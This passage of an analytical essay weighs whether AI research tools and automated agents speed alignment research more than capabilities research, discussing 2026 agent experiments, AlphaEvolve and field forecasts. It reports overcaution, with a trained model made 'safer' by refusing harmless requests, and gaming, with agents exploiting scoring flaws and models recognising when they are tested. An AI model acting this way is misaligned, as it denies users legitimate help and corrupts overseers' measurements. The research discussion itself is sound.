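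The commenter expected the reverse. Researchers in directions that the tool sped up tenfold would look far more productive, and few people would choose to look slow. When someone makes slow progress, neither they nor an outsider can easily tell whether the direction is difficult or the person is bad at the job. People would also take rapid progress as a sign that a direction was promising, so they would misjudge the directions where the tool helped least.

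An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A field has 100 researchers, 50 working on dead ends and 50 on true directions, and each produces one result a year. Once they have the tool, the dead ends yield 500 results a year and the true directions yield 100. If nobody changes direction, useful output doubles from 50 to 100. But suppose researchers gradually follow the results, until five-sixths of them work on dead ends, matching the dead ends' share of those 600 results. Only about 17 remain in the true directions, and they produce about 33 useful results a year, a third fewer than before the tool existed. The field's total output has grown from 100 results a year to almost 870, so it appears to be flourishing.

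The harm depends on how much more the tool speeds up dead ends than true directions. If it sped up dead ends threefold and true directions twofold, the same movement of people would leave 40 in the true directions. They would produce 80 useful results a year, still well above the original 50. With a twofold gain in the true directions, useful results would fall back to 50 if the gain in the dead ends were sixfold.

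Nobody has measured the gap, and the commenter called the scenario speculation, but it has a plausible cause. If reaching a solution requires patterns of thought that rarely appear in human writing, a model trained on that writing will be least fluent in them. Chen and colleagues found that models propose connections between existing papers far more often than human researchers do. This gives the explanation some support, though it doesn't show that the neglected kinds of idea are the ones alignment needs.

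Capabilities research could drift in the same way, but not for long. Researchers abandon a dead end when it stops improving benchmarks or fails in a larger training run. The tenfold speed-up might even help by making dead ends fail sooner. In conceptual alignment research, people can keep publishing papers on a dead end indefinitely. So a tool that sped up both kinds of direction by the same amounts in both fields could advance capabilities research and set alignment research back.

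janus called the concerns "extremely valid" and didn't claim to be able to rule them out. Nobody can show of any research method that it won't distort people's incentives or judgement, janus replied, and even good habits such as posting work often for feedback, or trying to make ideas formal, favour some directions over others. Adding AI makes an old problem more pressing. janus proposed to manage it by keeping the person involved in every step of the thinking, so that they could notice something going wrong earlier than someone who only sees a finished product. Users should also allow for the fact that anyone can write quickly and fluently with a model. Another commenter hoped that having more approaches available would provide some balance.

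janus's reply is a fair defence against being singled out. It is less help to the argument for a differential gain, because capabilities researchers have an outside check on their methods and conceptual alignment researchers mostly don't. Keeping the person involved helps only if the person can feel the difference between thinking better and merely thinking more fluently, and janus conceded that a user might mistake one for the other.

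### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics depends on ideas, as alignment theory does, and for most of its history it has needed little or no compute. But it also has a very reliable check, which alignment theory lacks. Mathematicians can confirm a proof that none of them could have found, and a computer can confirm one written in a formal language. Arguments about alignment tend to conflate depending on ideas with lacking such a check.

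In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI does well mainly at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check because a single object settles the question. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

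A field can therefore be short of ideas, run few experiments, and still gain a great deal from AI. This is evidence against the view that theory is inherently slow. It also suggests that people who had hopes for alignment theory were partly right, because a field that doesn't have to wait for experiments can move very fast once ideas are easy to produce.

These results are much weaker evidence for human-steered text generation, because they came from capable AI systems that can work through long proofs. Nobody got them by picking among paragraphs from a base model, though people had been able to brainstorm with language models for years before the results began to appear. The reliable check probably also helped developers create these systems, because they can reward a model for every correct proof in training. They can't train a model that way in a field without a check, so the field may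 lack both capable systems and a way to judge their output.

The problems in djbinder's list also had exact statements before any AI system attempted them. Mathematicians had already decided what would count as an answer, and much of alignment theory is stuck at that step. Once somebody has defined, say, what it means to defend a model against a hidden backdoor, others can prove theorems about the definition and check the proofs. But no proof can show that the definition captures what people were worried about, so AI systems that are excellent at proofs could produce many correct theorems about the wrong definition. Carlsmith notes that capturing the original worry is often supposed to be the main contribution of formal alignment work, and that checking whether a definition does so takes ordinary, fallible thinking.

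Some branches of alignment have checks comparable to those in mathematics, or at least in experimental science. The mathematical theory of how networks learn yields theorems, and researchers can also test its predictions on small models. In interpretability, someone who believes that a certain feature makes a model give a false answer can alter the feature and see whether the answer changes. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about judging alignment work, makes an exception for interpretability because people can see the results and confirm that they are good. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and another team tries to discover it. Because the first team knows the answer, the exercise shows which methods work on planted objectives, though perhaps not which work on objectives that arise by themselves. Researchers can also score progress on some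 problems, such as reducing how often models cheat.

The same approach could measure how well people judge conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding readers who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps those readers do better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose outcomes the experimenters know but which an AI system hasn't seen. To test human-steered text generation, experimenters could give researchers in both fields a mixture of sound and subtly flawed ideas, including some that people had steered a model to produce, and compare how many flawed ideas each group accepted. For theory, the experimenters would have to plant the flaws themselves, since there are few settled results to draw on.

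Until someone runs such a test, the evidence suggests that premise 4 holds reasonably well for capabilities research and experimental alignment research, but poorly for alignment research that rests on argument alone. This weakens the case for a differential gain, because good new concepts are hardest to recognise in the work that most needs them. Interpretability and auditing have good checks, but the people who do them mostly need more labour and experiments.

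## What changes when AI agents propose and test the ideas?

A language model in a program like Loom can suggest a training method but can't test it, while an automated researcher can do both. In 2026 Anthropic twice had teams of AI agents propose and test ideas for alignment problems that had a numerical score. In April the agents did better when people gave them different directions to explore, but in August they did no better with experienced researchers' ideas than without them.

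### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems that know more than they do. Wen and colleagues used a chat model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and a base model with four billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

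A student that copies all its teacher's mistakes gains nothing from being stronger. Wen and colleagues therefore measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the same student gets when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time with correct labels. If the student reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.75.

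Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 including the training runs. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code through a forum.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so a method might win partly because it suited those test questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a stricter test of two of the leading methods on new subjects. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance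 on code.

Another leading method treats the teacher's label as evidence to weigh, not as the truth. Suppose the student's first impression gives reply A a 30 percent chance of being the better one, and the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time in such cases, chooses A. By Bayes's rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

The student then trains on "50 percent" instead of a confident "A". After each round of training, the method repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

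Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a point, which chance could explain. The model's first impressions were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that asking only for a one-letter answer was too crude a way to elicit those impressions. This was a single trial of a method that wasn't the agents' best, so it is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail in production, but it also gave no example of one that succeeded.

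### Nine starting points

People first gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then chose their own ideas. A second team of nine, which received no directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions.

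Wen and colleagues measured variety by sorting the ideas into 11 families and calculating the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of agents working in each family. Nine agents in nine families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If five of them work in one family and four in another, it falls to 1 bit. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions and held up in the team with them.

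Copies of one model tend to make the same first guess, and a few words from a person can be enough to get them to try different ideas. This steering took very little human effort, since nine short prompts guided 800 hours of work. However, the experiment compared only two teams, so luck may explain some of the difference between them.

More detailed guidance seemed to hurt the agents' results. In preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one, because they rushed into full training runs when a quick, small test would have exposed a bad assumption. Agents also did worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for them in advance. Many of those ideas were variations on one approach, and others sounded principled but failed after the agents had committed compute to them.

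Because of these results, Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main limit on alignment research. Several directions they had expected to fail worked, which made them doubt the value of researchers' intuition about promising ideas when agents can test many ideas cheaply. Understanding and checking the agents' solutions also took them far less time than devising those solutions would have. But people still had to decide what to measure, and the agents sometimes raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

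A good enough solution to weak-to-strong supervision might eventually ease that problem too. If a strong model can learn the right lesson from a weak teacher's unreliable labels, people's unreliable judgements might be enough to train agents to assess research that has no score. Anthropic gives this as a reason for choosing to work on weak-to-strong supervision. It would require a method that works across many subjects, and the mixed results on code suggest that the agents hadn't found one.

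### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for a remedy for up to 48 hours. On each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

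The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated c, the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5, but one that closes 90 percent on two and nothing on the third scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

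Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 written proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues implemented each proposal as written, trained the model three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

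On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people closing 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The agents' result is also inflated because it was the highest of roughly 150 scores for each fault. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

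The larger problem is that the researchers never saw how their ideas scored. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. An experienced researcher who saw a zero would change the settings or try something else, as the agents could after every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that 150 rounds of testing help more than eight hours of thought, but it doesn't show whether the agents or the researchers had better initial ideas.

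### Human ideas as a head start

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the human ideas would help the agents. In 30 new runs, agents began by faithfully implementing one researcher's proposal and could then change or abandon it. In another 30 runs, agents chose their own starting points. The two groups reached similar scores.

In a further test, each of the five agents in a team started with a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks. These teams began with more variety than teams whose members all had the same idea (1.9 bits against 1.5). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams had almost no variety. Across seven runs of each kind, the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

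The August result rests on many more runs than the April one, so it seriously challenges the view that people's directions help. But people gave different kinds of help in the two experiments. In April they pointed each agent towards a broad area and let it work out the details. In August they gave finished proposals for well-studied problems to agents that had already read a survey of the published remedies. If one published approach is clearly best, agents will find it wherever they start, and keeping them apart would only waste time.

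The August agents did converge. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer the better of two responses. Scores still kept rising, and results were no better for faults where the agents tried more varied methods. Convergence is therefore a problem only when the agents settle on the wrong approach, which is hard to tell from its score.

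Two more runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, used a language model to reject any proposal it rated too predictable. The novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66 on a 100-point scale, and their performance scores were at least as good as before. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

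The human ideas scored only 36 and 41 on the same scale, so they were no more unusual than what the agents proposed unprompted. This may be why they didn't help. Human-steered text generation might still help, because its users want stranger ideas than researchers normally have. But a program can also prompt for strange ideas, without anyone choosing paragraphs. If agents gain nothing from proposals that specialists spent up to a day on, ordinary suggestions from a brainstorming session are unlikely to help them more.

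### Agents in capabilities research

Capabilities researchers had been using the same loop for longer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further proposals. The system made one part of the code for training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23 percent faster. This cut total training time by 1 percent, which by Amdahl's law implies that the part had taken up about 5 percent of it. The system also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

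A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of Google's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it in designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a case where ideas directly replaced compute.

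AlphaEvolve works on code that already has a clear purpose. Open-ended research is harder, and Si's earlier studies found that a model's research ideas seem better before people test them than after. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models propose 50 or 80 ideas per round. A program turned the ideas into code and ran them, and the results went into the prompt for the next round.

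They tried this on two problems, with ten rounds for each. On the first, improving a small model's mathematics, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, just above the 68.8 percent of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. On the second, the NanoGPT speedrun contest that METR also used, the best model cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry took only 2.1. So the agents looked as good as students doing a course assignment, but far worse than specialists who had built on one another's entries.

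Si and colleagues also found that, with the same total of 240 ideas, GPT-5 did significantly better on the speedrun when it received the results of earlier rounds than when it produced all 240 without feedback and kept the best. Human-steered text generation lies between these two methods, because the person's choices guide what the model writes next but are based on how good an idea looks, not on whether it worked.

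These agents ran out of new ideas too. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose ideas that scored well. At the start of training, 51 of every 128 ideas were one of two simple changes to the speedrun code, and by the end 119 were. The average score rose during training, but the best score didn't.

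For example, suppose a simple idea runs successfully 90 percent of the time and then gets a reward of 0.3, while an ambitious one runs successfully 30 percent of the time and gets 0.5. Failed runs get nothing, so the average reward is 0.27 for the simple idea and 0.15 for the ambitious one. Training therefore favours the simple idea, although research benefits more from the ambitious one. This is a reason to expect convergence on simple ideas in any field that trains its agents on average results, whether the field is short of compute or ideas.

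In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that the company means a system that works on clearly specified problems while people direct it, and that can handle projects an experienced researcher would need several days to finish. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

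### Cost, scale and transfer

The table compares the four projects. The chip-hours are calculated from the length of each training run and leave out the compute used to run the agents.

| Project | Field | Cost or time | How far the results carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Alignment | $18,000 for 800 agent-hours | No significant gain on a production model |
| Chen and colleagues | Alignment | About 75 chip-hours for 150 methods | Worked on models up to 4.7 times larger |
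| Si and colleagues | Capabilities | About 2,700 chip-hours for 800 speedrun ideas | Not tested on larger models |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | Days instead of weeks of expert work | In use across Google's data centres |

The clearest practical successes are in capabilities research. AlphaEvolve has an advantage because Google can measure savings in its data centres directly, while Chen and colleagues had to use benchmarks and simulated conversations as proxies for how a model would behave with real users.

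Agents are also much cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude and $150 an hour for each human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one human proposal that took the full eight hours. The chips cost extra, but not much when each method trains a small model for half an hour.

Larger models change this. Chen and colleagues also had agents tackle ten faults at once in two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run gave 12 agents eight H100 chips apiece for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run would cost about $24,000 to $48,000. Alignment researchers who automate their thinking may therefore run short of chips, as capabilities researchers have.

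The August study came closer than the April one to improving a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet was improving the same kind of audit score that Anthropic used to judge the result, and nobody tested whether the gains would last after extensive further training on other tasks.

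Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as the problems get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues warn that automation could then improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

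### The human as the slow step

Commenters on *Cyborgism* anticipated much of this in 2023. The sceptic who applied Amdahl's law to human-steered text generation saw the person as the slow serial step, and expected agents to overtake steered tools because an agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to read and choose.

The reply conceded that fully autonomous AI would probably outcompete human-steered AI eventually. But it argued that nobody knew how far human-steered AI could go before then, so people should build the tools and knowledge to stay involved for as long as they could. Another commenter pointed out that working at human speed also limits how much damage a person and a model can do together.

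Results on problems with a score have supported the sceptic. The August agents tried about 150 methods for one fault in two days. If a person had spent half an hour on each method, the reading alone would have taken 75 hours, or more than nine working days. A Loom user, who chooses after every paragraph, would have delayed the agents far longer.

But a person can steer without being involved in every step. In April, people steered only once, by writing nine directions at the start. Even if that took a whole morning, it added little to five days of work. So the sceptic's argument, though strong against choosing every paragraph, is weak against choosing a direction.

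But people who steer less often lose the early warning that janus expected from involving a person in every step. Someone who sets a direction and comes back after 800 agent-hours has to judge finished work. Wen and colleagues could still understand everything their agents proposed, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest training agents to keep their work legible, which might preserve some of what janus wanted without making the agents wait for a person.

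### What is left to steer

The choice of what to measure made far more difference to the August agents than their starting point did. Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a related one, and it made the model worse on another, widening the gap by 12 percent. Agents that were scored on several benchmarks at once found methods that also worked on new ones.

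People also had to anticipate how agents might raise the score in ways they didn't want. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version scored 48, and the best one that passed every check scored 22. The higher-scoring version had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests, which made it less useful, and Chen and colleagues had decided in advance not to allow this. Of the 73 versions they rejected in that run, 69 refused too much.

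Capabilities researchers do similar work. AlphaEvolve's users start by describing their problem and giving the system a simple program to improve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring. They often noticed what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

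Human-steered text generation could plausibly help with this. A researcher designing a test for deception could ask a model for 50 ways to pass the test while still deceiving people, discard the silly ones and close the loopholes that remain. Variety is valuable because a single missed loophole can spoil the test, and each suggestion is specific enough for a person to check. No experiment has measured how much this would help. An ordinary assistant might suggest loopholes as well as a base model does, and an agent could also try out each one.

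Researchers can also use the two kinds of tool together. Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers use agents to find out how well a direction would work, or which details of a method matter. Someone could brainstorm with a model in the afternoon, choose ten ideas and have agents test them overnight. This would add a quick check on whether an attractive idea is true, which human-steered text generation has always lacked. A capabilities researcher could use this check for almost any idea that a small training run can test, but an alignment theorist would often have no experiment for the agents to run.

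## Which kinds of research would gain most, and would that be enough?

Both fields contain several kinds of research, and a brainstorming tool wouldn't help them all equally. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts the order in which AI will make ten kinds of research ten times faster than they are today. It is about automation, not human-steered text generation, but it rates each kind on how much it needs compute, how much it needs insight and how good its feedback is. We can use those ratings to estimate where a tool that only supplies ideas would help most.

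### Ten areas and seven factors

Five of the areas belong to AI safety, which is slightly broader than alignment. They are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check), AI control (using a model safely even if it may be working against its users) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pretraining algorithms, post-training methods, training data, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the efficiency of training and running models.

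The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, giving higher ratings where AI could speed up the work more easily. An area's score is the weighted average

score = Σ(weight × rating) / Σ(weight)

Feedback quality and freedom from compute limits each have a weight of 2.5, and together they make up 58 percent of the total. A low need for insight has a weight of 1.5, and short tasks have a weight of 1. The other three factors are companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk that scheming AI systems sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2). The table shows the averages for the three factors that matter most here.

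| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Good feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little need for insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Score on all seven factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Safety research needs much less compute, as the argument for a differential gain assumes. But its disadvantage on feedback slightly outweighs that advantage, and it has a further disadvantage on insight. The forecaster therefore expects most capabilities areas to speed up first.

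The averages hide large differences within each field. Pretraining algorithms rate only 2.12 on compute, while agent scaffolding rates 6.62, almost the same as scalable oversight. Premise 1, that capabilities research is compute-limited, is therefore much truer of pretraining than of scaffolding. Scaffolding also has the highest overall score, 7.35. Alignment theory has the lowest, 4.04, despite rating 10 out of 10 on compute.

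These figures look more precise than they are, because the second decimal place comes from averaging guesses. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed some papers from each area and read AI-written reports on its researchers' daily work. For insight, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ten papers per area. The forecaster then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings and combined them with the human ones, giving the human judgement five eighths of the weight. The forecaster warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, and that the method ignores how easily people can divide up the work or move between areas.

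### Counting insight as an opening

In the forecast, an area that needs a lot of insight gets a low rating, because AI systems have been better at routine work. But the argument for human-steered text generation is that such an area has the most to gain from a tool that supplies ideas. The recalculation below, which is not part of the forecast, therefore replaces each insight rating with 11 minus that rating, so a 2 becomes a 9. It keeps the forecast's other ratings and its weights.

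| Version of the score | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| Insight reversed | 5.40 | 5.89 |
| Insight reversed, feedback left out | 6.21 | 5.23 |
| Insight as published, feedback left out | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Insight reversed, scheming and company incentives left out | 5.72 | 5.54 |

Reversing insight alone closes more than half of the gap, but capabilities research stays ahead. Leaving out feedback as well, which assumes that every area can judge ideas equally well, puts safety research ahead by about a point. With insight reversed and feedback included, safety research would catch up if its average feedback rating rose from 3.4 to about 5.1. That is still below the feedback rating for capabilities research.

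The last row is also a reasonable variant, because someone choosing among paragraphs from a small base model has little reason to worry about sabotage and doesn't need a company to take an interest. Safety research then leads by a fifth of a point, but raising the weight on feedback from 2.5 to 3 would put capabilities research back in the lead. The inputs are too rough for such a small lead to mean much. Whether researchers can judge ideas makes a bigger difference than any other single factor in the table.

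Alignment theory's rank changes most. It is last of the ten areas in the published forecast, sixth when insight is reversed, and first, with 7.10, when feedback is also left out. Interpretability is then second, with 6.67. So the people who would gain most from human-steered text generation may be the few theorists with enough experience to recognise a good concept without an experiment.

Some work can also use large amounts of mediocre text. Ben West, who works on training data, suggested in the comments that the forecast should have rated areas on whether quantity matters more than quality. Having many mediocre ideas about pretraining is of little use. But control researchers, who need to know whether a monitor would catch a misbehaving model, can use many examples of an attacker inserting a backdoor, even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. The forecaster agreed and added evaluations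 of dangerous capabilities as another example. Work on training data would benefit too, so the gains wouldn't be limited to safety research.

### When tests take weeks

Another commenter thought the forecast underrated a coming problem for capabilities research. A lab can currently learn a lot about a model from tasks that take minutes or hours. Once models do well on most week-long tasks, the obvious way to tell whether a new version is better is to give it even longer tasks and wait for the results. The lab must then speed up the tests or find a quicker proxy for them. The commenter first described this as a problem of task length, but later decided the problem was feedback.

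Two areas of capabilities research avoid this problem. Efficiency research holds a model's abilities fixed, so it doesn't need to measure them again. Pretraining already has a good proxy, which is how well a model predicts text, though someone else in the discussion expected that proxy to weaken when training text starts to run out in the early 2030s.

Alignment researchers have never had a direct test of the most dangerous systems, so they already use proxies, many of which are short.

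If the commenter is right, the gap between the fields could close. With insight reversed, the two scores would be equal if the feedback ratings for post-training, training data and scaffolding each fell by about 2.8 points. That drop is large but not absurd for labs that have to wait weeks to learn whether a change worked.

Alignment tests may be getting worse too. As Chen and colleagues warned, some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) points to models that recognise when they are being tested. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found signs of this in 29 percent of test transcripts, although the model wrote about it in only about 1 percent. Researchers learn little from a short test if the model behaves well only because it is being tested. Better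 models could therefore make feedback slower in capabilities research and less trustworthy in alignment research, and it isn't clear which field would suffer more.

### How much a lead would buy

Even if alignment researchers gain more from a tool, alignment research may not be finished in time. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level of ability in ten years at today's pace, and a tool makes alignment research 30 percent faster and capabilities research 10 percent faster. AI then reaches the dangerous level in 9.1 years, during which alignment researchers do as much work as they would have done in 11.8 years without the tool. That is enough only if they would have finished at least 85 percent of the necessary work in ten years without it. If the percentages were swapped, they would do only 8.5 years' worth of work.

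These gains are for whole fields, so they depend on how many researchers use the tool. If it makes each alignment researcher who uses it 30 percent faster, but only a quarter of them do, the field gains 7.5 percent. Capabilities research gains just as much if three quarters of its researchers use the tool and it makes each of them 10 percent faster. So wider adoption in capabilities research could cancel a threefold advantage per user in alignment research.

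Capabilities researchers at the large companies have the newest models, money to run them and colleagues who build tools for them. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that safety researchers should already prioritise using AI in their work. It is a personal post by someone at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The January forecast similarly recommends workshops on AI tools, changes to how organisations divide up their work, and detailed research proposals that AI systems can carry out while people concentrate on concepts.

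The forecaster also recommends recording brainstorming sessions and publishing the transcripts, because AI systems that learn from them might become better at safety research. Loom users already have such records, since the program keeps every branch they rejected. Publishing them could also help capabilities researchers, because a record of how people choose among ideas might teach an automated researcher to choose better in any field. The forecaster concedes that building tools for safety research carries a significant risk of speeding up capabilities research, but expects safety to gain much more.

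The forecaster suggests that companies give safety researchers a head start by using each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If each model lasts six months and makes research in both fields 20 percent faster, safety researchers complete 7.2 months' worth of work in that time and capabilities researchers complete 7.0. If the model triples the pace, the figures are 18 and 16. The head start therefore matters little with a modest tool but a lot with a powerful one, which is also when a company would lose the most by waiting.

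### A small field beside a large one

Safety research is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The technical group had grown from about 300 in 2022, or about 26 percent a year. A tool that made every technical safety researcher 30 percent faster would add about as much as 14 months of that growth, which would be worthwhile but not transformative.

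Safety staff are a small minority inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a rough count of 373 people working on AI safety at four labs, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. But that total includes salespeople, lawyers and all other staff. If only a quarter of the employees did research, for example, the number of safety staff would equal about 14 percent of the number of researchers.

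Publications don't reveal the true share either. Lennart Finke tried to measure it in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, using a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share of safety research was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. But the analysis missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, which may explain at least some of Anthropic's decline. Commenters also noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Safety work is easier to publish, so it can make up a much larger share of a company's publications than of its staff's working hours.

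Alignment research may not need to match capabilities research in size, because making AI safe might take much less work than making it powerful. If the problem were easy, 600 people might be enough. Nobody knows how much work it will take, so a larger gain per alignment researcher could be enough even if the field stays smaller. The difference in size does mean that a lot depends on where companies assign people.

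### Whether companies keep the share fixed

If companies kept alignment's share of their resources at 5 percent, as one commenter suggested in the 2025 discussion, a tool that sped up alignment research more than capabilities research would raise the ratio of alignment work to capabilities work. Suppose a company has five alignment researchers and 95 capabilities researchers. If the tool makes the first group 30 percent faster and the second 10 percent faster, the groups do the work of 6.5 and 104.5 people. For every 100 units of capabilities work, the company then gets 6.2 units of alignment work instead of 5.3.

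If the company moves one of its five alignment researchers to capabilities, that figure falls to 4.9, lower than before it had the tool. Keeping the share of researchers working on alignment fixed therefore matters more than having the tool.

A company might have a reason to move that person if, as another commenter suspected, it funds only as much alignment work as its products need. Such a company would need fewer alignment researchers the more the tool helped them. If the work got 30 percent faster, for example, 3.8 researchers could do what five did before, and the company could assign the rest to something else.

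Others in the discussion were more hopeful, because customers want some of the same things as alignment researchers. A company that could protect its agents from prompt injection, or make them dependable in high-stakes decisions, would have a better product. This is a good reason to expect companies to pay for such research, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pay for theory. In the January forecast, companies' incentive to automate alignment theory has a rating of 1.88, the lowest of the ten areas, while every capabilities area has at least 8.75. Companies therefore have the least reason to fund the area that might gain most from better ideas, although a theorist can brainstorm with an openly released model without their help.

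In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Michael Dickens also argued that competition would stop a leading company from changing its priorities. He expected the first company with human-level AI to be at most a few months ahead of the next. The leader would say that it couldn't spare its AI for alignment yet, and would keep saying so until its systems were dangerous. The companies might answer that they will behave differently once the danger is closer. Dickens would find this easier to believe if they were already putting safety ahead of capabilities.

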